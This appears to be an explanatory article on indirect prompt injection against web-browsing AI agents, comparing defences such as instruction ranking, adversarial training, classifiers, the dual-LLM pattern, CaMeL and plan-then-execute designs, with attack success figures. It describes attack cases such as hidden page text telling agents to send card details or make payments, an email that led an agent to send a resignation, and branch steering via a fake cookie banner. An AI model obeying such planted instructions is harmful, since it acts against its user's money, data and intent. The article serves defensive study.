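# Limiting the Influence of a Single Web Page on an AI Agent's Actions

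## How a web page comes to affect what an agent does

An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. The actions may be searches, clicks, messages or purchases, and many agents take them on the open web, where anyone can publish. For example, a shopping agent reads reviews by strangers, and a deep-research agent, which runs many searches and writes a cited report, reads many pages whose owners its user doesn't know. Because an agent chooses its next action partly based on what it has read, anyone who wrote one of those pages can affect what it does.

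Some web page authors try to influence an agent by addressing instructions to it, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Others publish false information. Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to limit the effect of a single page, but they disagree about whether instructions and falsehoods are one problem and about how much effect a page should have.

Some tasks require an agent to let page content influence its actions. An agent whose user wants the best-reviewed product, for example, has to take reviews into account. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a review of 78 papers on attacks and defences, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "context-dependent tasks" for jobs in which the agent may properly base its actions on what it finds along the way. They conclude that many existing defences and tests largely overlook such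 jobs, which makes a defence that discards page content look better than it is.

### The agent loop

A run begins when software combines the user's request with the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools, and passes all of it to the model. The model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a search. If it produces a tool request, the software carries it out, adds the result to the end of the model's previous input, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool request, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The context is all the text the model is given when it chooses the next action.

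An early version of the loop comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who had a language model answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They wrote the context at step t as

c_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, a_{t−1}, o_t)

where each o is an observation (something that came back from outside, such as the text of a page) and each a is an action. The agent picks its next action according to a policy π(a_t | c_t), that is, with probabilities that depend on the whole context. Suppose a web page arrives as o_3. It is then part of c_3, and also of c_4, c_5 and every later context up to c_30, unless something removes it. In Codex, as Bolin explains, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and the engineers want it that way, because the system can then reuse computation it has already done. So the text read at step 3 is normally still there, word for word, when the agent chooses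 what to do at step 30.

A page can also affect an agent's actions indirectly, through what the model writes after reading it. In ReAct, the model writes "thoughts" between actions. These don't change anything in the outside world, but they are added to the context. After reading a review, the model may note that one product looks best, and later steps then build on both the note and the review. What the agent reads also shapes its next search, and therefore which other pages it sees. Yao and colleagues classified a sample of failed runs by hand and attributed 23% of the failures to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had a hard time recovering. These failures were accidental, and involved a 2022 model and an encyclopedia that wasn't written to mislead it, but they show how much one poor result can disrupt the steps that follow.

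A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a long run pushes the conversation past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter set of items that represents the whole. The page's wording may disappear, but a claim the model took from it can survive, perhaps without any note of its source. The agent would then have trouble discounting that claim later.

A web page can affect an agent's actions only if it enters the agent's context. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues found that ordinary queries never retrieved malicious text that hadn't been adapted for retrieval, but that an attacker can overcome this obstacle.

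### Why the request and the page look alike to the model

A language model receives its instructions and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that it works on. The software labels the different parts of this sequence. In OpenAI's interface, each message in the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), and tool results are a separate type of item. But these labels are also input to the model, and they work only if it has learned to follow them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels and delimiters as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that untrusted text can imitate trusted text because the model processes the context as one sequence.

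In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form on a website, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. They write the command in advance, and the database engine treats whatever the visitor types as a value, even if it looks like a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. He writes that "there is only ever 'next token'", meaning that the model predicts a continuation from all the text so far, with no separate channel for commands. He infers that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection.

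That is a judgement about current models, not a proof. The *Lifecycle* survey lists research that aims to supply the missing boundary, including typed regions of the context and outside programs that decide which content may authorise an action. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) provides some evidence for the pessimistic view. It compared system prompts (developers' standing instructions) from four public collections with 50,000 user messages from a chat dataset. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the user messages, depending on which of three tokenizers was used. This is good evidence against any scheme that sorts instructions from data by vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that a model cannot tell them apart at all, since people use the same vocabulary for orders and descriptions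 and distinguish them by who is speaking and in what setting. Chat messages are also rather different from web pages.

The text a model receives from a page may differ from what a human visitor sees. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, published a fake council page about bin collections and hid six instructions to AI assistants in it. Four came out of text extraction as ordinary page text, in the same form as the collection days. A user who opens the page to check on the agent may therefore find nothing wrong with it.

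### Injected instructions and misleading content

An injected instruction is text placed in a source to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. A source here is one retrieved web page, or the part of a page that one party controls. In a mild example from David C, a job applicant hides a line in a CV asking the recruiter's screening system to approve them for interview. The recruiter wanted the system to assess the CV, but it returns the decision the applicant wrote.

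Misleading content makes false or slanted claims but gives the agent no instructions. In a harmless case, BBC reporter Thomas Germain posted an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. As he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he put the article on his personal website, which gets little traffic, and cited a contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then repeated the claim, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. One page was enough here, but Gizmodo points out that practically nobody searches for the topic, so there was little else for the systems to find. A false claim about a popular product would have to compete with other pages.

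The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and researchers at first assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places commands in text that the model will retrieve, such as a web page. They used it to attack real systems, including the GPT-4 version of Microsoft's Bing Chat, and test applications of their own. They argued that processing untrusted text had become comparable to running a stranger's program, and warned that an injection could outlast the session if the agent copied it into a stored memory. In some of their demonstrations, the model searched for further evidence to support the planted text, although they noted that the user's follow-up questions may have prompted those searches.

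Greshake and colleagues gave demonstrations and a taxonomy of threats, but no systematic success rates. Their taxonomy already includes manipulated content, such as a wrong summary of a document, but that distortion starts with an instruction to the model, which Germain's page did not need.

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an early attack could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include direct instructions to visiting agents. As models became less likely to obey such text, attackers borrowed from social engineering, which means deceiving people into misusing their access, and surrounded the request with a plausible story. Cruder attacks still occur. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) identified injected instructions across thousands of real pages and hosts, and most of the instructions were built from a fairly small set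 of templates. These counts show that people are attempting such attacks, but they don't measure how often agents comply.

### An example: buying an antivirus program

Suppose a user asks an agent to choose an antivirus program and buy it for at most $60 with a saved card. The agent takes about thirty steps to search, read ten pages, compare the programs, visit a shop and pay. An attacker controls one of the ten pages, and the agent reads it at step 3.

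In case A, the attacker's page contains an instruction to send the card details to an outside address. In case B, the page falsely states that a product the attacker has invented won an independent laboratory test, but it contains no instruction.

Attacks much like Case A occur on the real web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text intended to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Case B has the same setup as Germain's experiment, but with money at stake.

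Two terms from computer security describe the difference. Control flow is which actions the agent takes, and in what order. Data flow is which values, such as a name, a price or an address, pass from a source into an action. The attack in case A changes the control flow by adding an action that is not part of the task, sending the card details. In case B the agent can search, read, compare and pay exactly as the user would expect. The harm comes through the data flow, when the name of the invented product passes from the attacker's page into the purchase. The two cases overlap somewhat, because the false claim in case B might also lead the agent to run an extra search, and the instruction in case A also supplies a value, the address to which the card details go.

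A sink is an action that can do harm if untrusted text has influenced it. OpenAI uses the term when explaining that an attacker needs both a way to influence the system and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The example has two sinks, sending data and paying. A simple rule might catch case A, because the user never asked the agent to send card details to a third party. Case B is harder to catch because the user did ask the agent to pay, and the purchase stays under $60, uses the right card and breaks none of the user's rules. The spending limit caps the financial loss, but the user may also end up installing an unknown program.

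The influence of a source is how much the agent's later actions would differ if that source had contained something else. We can estimate this by running the agent twice with the same request and the same other nine pages, first with the attacker's page and then with an honest page in its place. If the agent buys the invented product in the first run and an established one in the second, the attacker's page had a large influence on the purchase. If the false claim leads the agent to search for the laboratory test, but it finds no trace of the test and buys the established product in both runs, the attacker's page influenced a search but not the purchase. Models choose their outputs partly at random, so a careful comparison takes many runs, and formal definitions use probabilities.

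Sometimes a page should influence what the agent does. If one of the ten pages had been a genuine report from the laboratory, the user would want it to affect the choice, perhaps decisively.

### Where a bound can sit

Wang and colleagues sort defences against injection by whether they act on the text, the model or the execution of actions. In case B, a developer also has to consider how the agent treats claims that may be false. That gives five places to limit a page's influence. Each is the basis of a different view, and a developer can set limits at several of them at once.

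- The bound can sit in the model's response to the text: developers train the model, or filter what it receives, so that it does not follow the instruction to send the card details.
- It can sit in what text reaches the planner, the model that chooses the actions: a second model with no power to act reads the pages and returns only restricted answers, such as a product name and a price.
- Another view lets the agent read freely and limits what it may do afterwards, with software outside the model that blocks a risky transmission or payment, or asks the user to confirm it.
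- On the fourth view the bound lies in how the agent checks claims, so that it looks for the laboratory's own results before it relies on a page's account of them.
- The last view limits how much each source counts, so that one page out of ten cannot settle the purchase by itself.

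## Training and filtering so that the model ignores injected instructions

The most direct solution to case A of the antivirus example is a model that reads the attacker's page, ignores the order to send the card details because it didn't come from the user, and carries on comparing programs. Nothing else about the agent has to change. It still reads every page in full, so it can do jobs that depend on what it finds along the way, and website owners don't have to do anything. Developers can also measure how well a model resists injected instructions and improve that resistance from one release to the next.

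Recent results make relying on the model's own resistance to injected instructions a serious option. In browser tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, injected instructions succeeded in 3.70% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 with no outside safeguards running, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, called this resistance more exciting than the model's other scores (quoted in Willison, 2026). If success rates keep falling like this, cutting an agent off from page text or making it ask permission at every step would make it less useful in order to prevent attacks that rarely work.

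### Marking untrusted text and ranking instructions

The simplest methods leave the model unchanged and add text around the page. Spotlighting inserts special delimiter tokens to separate trusted from untrusted text, and a standing instruction tells the model which to follow. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that both methods assume an attacker succeeds by distracting the model from the user's task, so they make that task more prominent. They tested both on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks, and found that its built-in fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

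Delimiters help only if the model ignores instructions inside them, so developers also train it to do so. They train it on examples in which a tool result contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, until it completes the request and ignores the instruction. They want the model to apply the same ranking to text it has never seen: the developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's request, and a web page has no authority to give instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained in a similar way.

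OpenAI tests the ranking with indirect prompt injections and with direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's or the system's instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its newest flagship model resisted 99.99% of the direct attacks and 99.79% of the indirect ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of the indirect attacks, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about eighteen. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that the older figure is a share of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in use. The same caution applies to the new figure.

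### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained only on old attacks may fail on new ones, so OpenAI trains a second model to invent new attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the method for the agent in Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. The attacker model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which simulates how the agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and repeats the process several times before choosing a final version.

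OpenAI trains this attacker by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to success. The method suits the problem because a harmful task can take the agent tens or hundreds of steps, and success is clear only at the end. The attacker also has access to the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't disclose to outsiders.

In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently defeat it. By December 2025, the company had released one such version to all Atlas users. It also uses the attack records to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

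The successor to this attacker, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), trains alongside its targets. The attacker model earns a reward when it makes a defender model fail, and a varied group of defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. If defenders were rewarded only for resisting, they could score well by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find stronger and more varied attacks. On a copy of an earlier red-teaming competition, GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One family of direct attacks, whose success rate reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1, now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

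OpenAI says that this training left the model's normal capabilities unaffected and that it also checked for needless refusals. If so, the method does what its supporters promise, although the evidence is OpenAI's own. The internal robustness figures also come from the same family of automated attackers that the models trained against. A harder test uses attacks from Gray Swan, a security company that collects successful attacks from public competitions. On a selection of these, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fifteen independent attempts with a 0.21% chance each would give an attacker only about a 3% chance of success. The two tests aren't equivalent, because Gray Swan's attacks had already worked on other models, but the gap is a reason not to treat 0.21% as a general failure rate.

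### Classifiers that screen pages

A classifier is a separate model that inspects a page before the agent acts on it and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. A developer can update it without retraining the agent. Anthropic uses such classifiers, which it calls prompt injection probes, in many of its products. In its coding tests with extended reasoning on, the probes cut the share of injection attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. When Opus 5 operated a computer through the screen, they cut the rate from 0.54% to 0.25% with extended reasoning on. With extended reasoning off, the rate was 0.39% without probes and 0.43% with them, a difference Anthropic attributes to noise.

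How much safeguards help depends on their quality. In an earlier test of Claude's browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Against Opus 4.5 without added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The original safeguards reduced that only to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%.

A stricter filter also blocks legitimate text more often. A software manual consists largely of instructions, and an agent installing a program needs to follow them. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by testing how a page changes a model's behaviour instead of how the page is worded. A defence called MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the page probably caused it. DataSentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key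 while ignoring the page's text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign that the page has changed the model's task.

### Attack rates for browsing agents in 2026

Anthropic's July figures are the most detailed for browsing. Its test uses 129 web environments that the models never saw in training, each with an attack that the agent is sure to encounter. The attacker gets ten attempts per environment, and a program checks whether the injection achieved its goal. Anthropic ran each model without safeguards and then in "auto mode", which adds the probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. These are the results with extended reasoning switched on:

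| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments broken within 10 attempts, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* qualifies its headline by noting that the zero failure rate holds only with auto mode on. Auto mode could still fail occasionally, because a test of 129 environments would find no failures about one time in twenty even if the true failure rate in environments like these were 2.3%.

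The table also suggests that models don't always improve with each release. Opus 5 resisted injected instructions much better than Opus 4.8, but Mythos 5, from Anthropic's most powerful class of models, did about as badly as Opus 4.8 and far worse than Sonnet 5. Greater general ability evidently doesn't guarantee this resistance. These figures are from mid-2026, and newer models have followed, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers.

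OpenAI's Gray Swan result for Astra combines coding, tool use and computer use, with no separate rate for browsing. In the closest available test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board. The board contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access, among other things. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed its instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% doesn't indicate how often Sol would misbehave in ordinary browsing.

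Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the company tests Chrome's browsing agent on thousands of imitation websites. A local proxy serves each imitation at what looks like the real address, so the agent is less likely to suspect a test. Attack success rates for the newest Gemini models come from a security vendor, PromptArmor. In its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks with five attempts per case, attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Opus 5. The margins of error run from about two to four percentage points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. The differences across the whole market are much larger than these margins, since attacks on the worst model, Grok 4.5, succeeded in 91.4% of cases.

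The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 10.0% within five attempts on this test, compared with 2.0% within fifteen attempts on Anthropic's version of the Gray Swan benchmark. The two tests use different attacks and tasks, so a success rate means very little unless the test and the number of attempts are also given.

### What a 1% rate amounts to

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

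1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a defence stops 99% of injection attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the success rate of each attempt from 1% to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 9.5%.

In practice, attempts are not independent. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to Gray Swan figures reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Attacks succeed within a few attempts in some scenarios but keep failing in others. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, where attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by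 the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

The Opus 5 browser results show the same clustering. A rate of 3.70% over 1,290 attempts is about 48 successes, and all of them fell in 11 environments, so an attack that worked at all worked about four times in ten. Users whose agents read one of those pages therefore face a much higher risk than the 3.70% average. A single injection on a public page can also reach every agent that reads it. If 100 agents each face a 1% risk, on average one of them does what the attacker wants, whether or not the attempts are independent.

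### Injections on the live web

The risk to users also depends on how many pages carry injections and how good those injections are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* summarises two investigations that Google and Forcepoint, a security company, published in April 2026. Google used an archive of two to three billion crawled pages a month, focused on static sites such as blogs, forums and comment sections, and excluded social media. Forcepoint searched public sites for telltale phrases addressed to language models. Many of the instructions they found were pranks or harmless guidance, such as a request to change the agent's tone. Others were meant to manipulate search results, keep agents away from a site, steal credentials or delete files. Forcepoint also found attempts to trigger payments.

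Google found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how common they are. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across several domains as a sign of organised tooling. Searches for stock phrases will tend to miss injections worded like ordinary business text, so sophisticated cases may be undercounted.

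Even crude attacks work on some models. In a Zscaler study published in July 2026 and reported by Mascellino, researchers ran their own agent with 26 models on a live scam page. The page was disguised as software documentation and contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key. Four of the 26 made the payment. An agent on a coding task has good reason to follow documentation, so any rule against following instructions from web pages is difficult to apply here.

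### Attackers who know the defence

The main objection to this view is that its low attack success rates come from weak tests. Nasr and Carlini's team, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that developers usually test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks or automated attacks not designed for that defence. A real attacker can study the defence first. The team therefore tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Every attack repeated a loop of proposing an injection, running it, scoring the result and revising the injection. Depending on the defence, the proposals came from gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search or people, including more than 500 participants in an online competition.

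Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had held the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attacks to as little as 1%, but they let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked. On a subset of scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared automated search with human attackers, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

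Many of the successful injections got past the filters because they looked like routine workplace notes, with no obvious harmful intent or attempt to override the user. Better engineering may not fix this, since a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of legitimate text.

These results may not fully apply to the products of 2026. By design, the attackers had ample computing power, and they used the filters' confidence scores to guide their search. The defences dated from 2025 or earlier, and two of them, Circuit Breakers and RPO, target misuse by users rather than attacks from web pages. The researchers also warn against comparing their numbers across defences. Their results are strong evidence against delimiters, training on a fixed set of attacks and the filters they tried, but weaker evidence against OpenAI's current approach. They point out that adversarial training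 has made image-recognition models robust when the attacks were optimised inside the training loop, and GPT-Red does roughly this for language models. In image recognition, however, the robustness covered only the kinds of attack used in training.

A good result in such a test does not prove that the defense works, because an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as the researchers put it. Designs that offer guarantees control what page text can reach the planner, rather than relying on the model to judge that text.

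### The case for layered defences

Developers mostly accept this. OpenAI compares injection to online scams and says it is unlikely ever to be fully solved, but expects its cycle of finding attacks and retraining to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Anthropic points out that its testers optimise their attacks against the exact scenarios used to score the model and make many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Nasr and colleagues themselves regard filters as useful, within limits, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Most of the attacks that the scans have found so far are unsophisticated.

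Several imperfect layers can also do better than one. If a page filter misses one attack in ten and an action filter independently misses one in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both. The failures may not be independent, though, since one injection might defeat both filters for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks got through even combined guardrails. Anthropic's layers are more varied than several text filters, because one examines incoming text and the other examines outgoing actions. The auto mode results suggest that this combination works well against the attacks in that test.

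Anthropic's point about unknown targets is weaker for a popular product, because an attacker can buy the same subscription as everyone else and practise in private, where failed attempts may alert nobody. OpenAI's GPT-Red, for example, practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and then attacked the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

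On this evidence, training and filtering greatly reduce the number of successful attacks, and developers have no good reason to leave them out. Whether the remaining failures are tolerable depends on what the agent can do. A 1% failure rate is a nuisance in an agent that only summarises pages, but much more serious in one that can pay with a saved card.

### The antivirus example

Every method in this section applies to case A. Delimiters mark the attacker's page as untrusted, training teaches the model not to follow instructions in a page to send card details anywhere, and a classifier may flag the text before the model acts on it. The agent can still use the page's prices and product descriptions, which is an advantage. But a page containing an attempt to steal the user's card details is a poor source on antivirus software, and training a model to ignore the injected instruction doesn't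 by itself teach it to distrust the rest of the page.

In case B the page contains no instructions, so a probe for injected instructions detects none. Ranking instructions doesn't help either, because the page's text isn't presented as having authority over the agent. Attack success rates don't measure this failure, since the agent buys an antivirus program, as the user asked.

Zscaler's second test comes close to case B. The researchers found a fake copy of a cryptocurrency service, with hidden text instructing agents to treat it as the authoritative site. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real service. When the researchers supplied the genuine site for comparison, the fake fooled none of the models. The page did contain an instruction, which a better-trained model might have ignored. But an attacker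 whose instructions stop working can leave them out and keep the false claim. OpenAI argues that detecting manipulation then becomes as hard as detecting a lie.

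## Keeping page text away from the model that chooses actions

Training and filtering can leave the attacker's text in the planner's context. The alternative is to keep page text out of that context entirely. A planner that never reads a page cannot obey an instruction on it, however it is worded, so this also protects against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Developers have to check which text the surrounding software can pass to the planner, but they don't have to estimate how persuasive an attacker can be.

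The agent usually still needs some information from the page, such as which product the reviewers prefer. The developer has to let that information affect the agent's actions without showing the planner the page, and every known way of doing this leaves the attacker some influence.

### The two-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the agent into two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the agent's developer assumes that an attacker could take control of it at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes messages between the two models.

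Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller instructions to fetch the email, store it as VAR1, and have VAR1 summarized. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display VAR2 to the user, without ever receiving the text of the email or the summary.

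Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to sort text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is one of those categories and then pass it to the model that chooses actions. The developer wrote the category names in advance, so they can't carry an injected instruction. Later designs for web agents rely heavily on this exception.

He also called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model's output also still reaches the user, so a malicious email could make the model produce a message that persuades the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

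### CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a further weakness, which Willison acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address. If an attacker has added text to the notes, the model may return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant then sends the document there. The attack changes the data flow but leaves the control flow intact, because the planner still chooses exactly the actions the user asked for.

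DeepMind's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds control over the values that pass between steps:

1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python, before the agent reads any untrusted text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a line needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and requires an answer of a stated type, such as an email address.
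3. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. An address that came out of an email carries a tag for that email, and so does anything the program computes from the address.
4. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags on its inputs against a security policy. It might send an email to a known address straight away, for instance, but ask the user about an unknown one.

For the antivirus purchase, a planner of this kind might write:

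```
products = shop.list_antivirus(max_price=60)
pages    = search("independent antivirus tests", limit=10)
choice   = ask_quarantined("Which product do these pages rate best?",
                           pages, options=products)
shop.buy(choice, card=saved_card)
```

Only the line that pays the shop uses the card, so in case A the program will not send the card details anywhere else, whatever instructions the attacker's page contains. The quarantined model can only return a name from the shop's list, but it can return the wrong one. The tags exist for that reason. They record that `choice` came from untrusted pages, so a policy could require the user's approval before the payment.

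The DeepMind team claim that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", but its policy checks can prevent it from completing tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, report that turning on the checks halves CaMeL's task completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own agent, whose checks are always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without checks, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. This suggests that an agent can track values without such a large drop in task completion, although the evidence covers only banking tasks and comes from the designers of the competing system.

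People also have to spend time writing the policies and keeping them up to date. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this, and also that users tire of too many approval requests. Willison adds that such users start approving everything.

### Why web pages are harder

AgentDojo's tools have names and typed inputs, so a planner knows what a tool for sending email does before it has read any data. On a website, the agent mostly clicks, types and scrolls, and the effect of a click depends on what is under it. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) points out that the same click command might complete a purchase, reply to a review or open an advertisement. The agent has to look at the page to find out which, and the page mixes the shop's own buttons with text by reviewers and advertisers. The paper concludes that CaMeL's advance planning can't be applied directly to the web.

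One way around this is to plan in advance for what the screen might show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a plan before it sees the screen, with branches for cookie banners, failed clicks and other likely situations. While the plan runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, a second quarantined model checks whether a predicted condition holds, and the interpreter takes the matching branch.

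These plans averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan went unused in any one run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

An attacker can't add a branch to such a plan but can sometimes choose which existing branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrated it with a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. Most browsing plans include a step to look for and dismiss a cookie banner, so the vision model returned the fake banner's position and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues don't expect a firm guarantee against branch steering, because CaMeL's policies need tools with a fixed meaning, which a click doesn't have.

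### Plan-then-execute web agents

Since clicks cause much of the trouble, *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, by Piet, Chow and colleagues at UC Berkeley (2026), proposes replacing them with a list of named operations for each website, such as searching for a product or adding it to a basket. Each operation would have documented inputs and effects. A planner could then write its whole program before reading any live content, as in CaMeL. This design is also called "plan-then-execute".

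One analysis examined the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of a shop, a forum, the code-hosting site GitLab and other sites. It found that a fixed program with no language model could do 81% of them. The other 19% needed a model only to interpret text while the program ran, for example to summarise reviews. No task required the agent to change its plan because of something it had read.

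That was an analysis on paper, and it assumed complete lists of operations, which most websites don't offer. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) then built such an agent, called Baya, for four of the WebArena sites. They had to construct the lists by hand. The forum had only 16 operations that software could call, enough for a third of its tasks, so the team wrote browser scripts for voting, replying and other missing operations. If a program fails on the live site, Baya's planner receives a restricted error message, for example that a search filter is invalid, and may rewrite the program up to three times. The message must not contain text written by the site's users, since an attacker could otherwise get text to the planner by causing errors.

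Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks. An ordinary agent with the same operations and a browser completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. On WASP, a benchmark of injections against web agents, no attack on Baya succeeded, while 16.2% and 25.5% of attacks on the two ordinary agents did, respectively. So separation doesn't always make an agent less capable, though it did make this one slower, at about 327 seconds per task compared with 87 and 60 for the ordinary agents.

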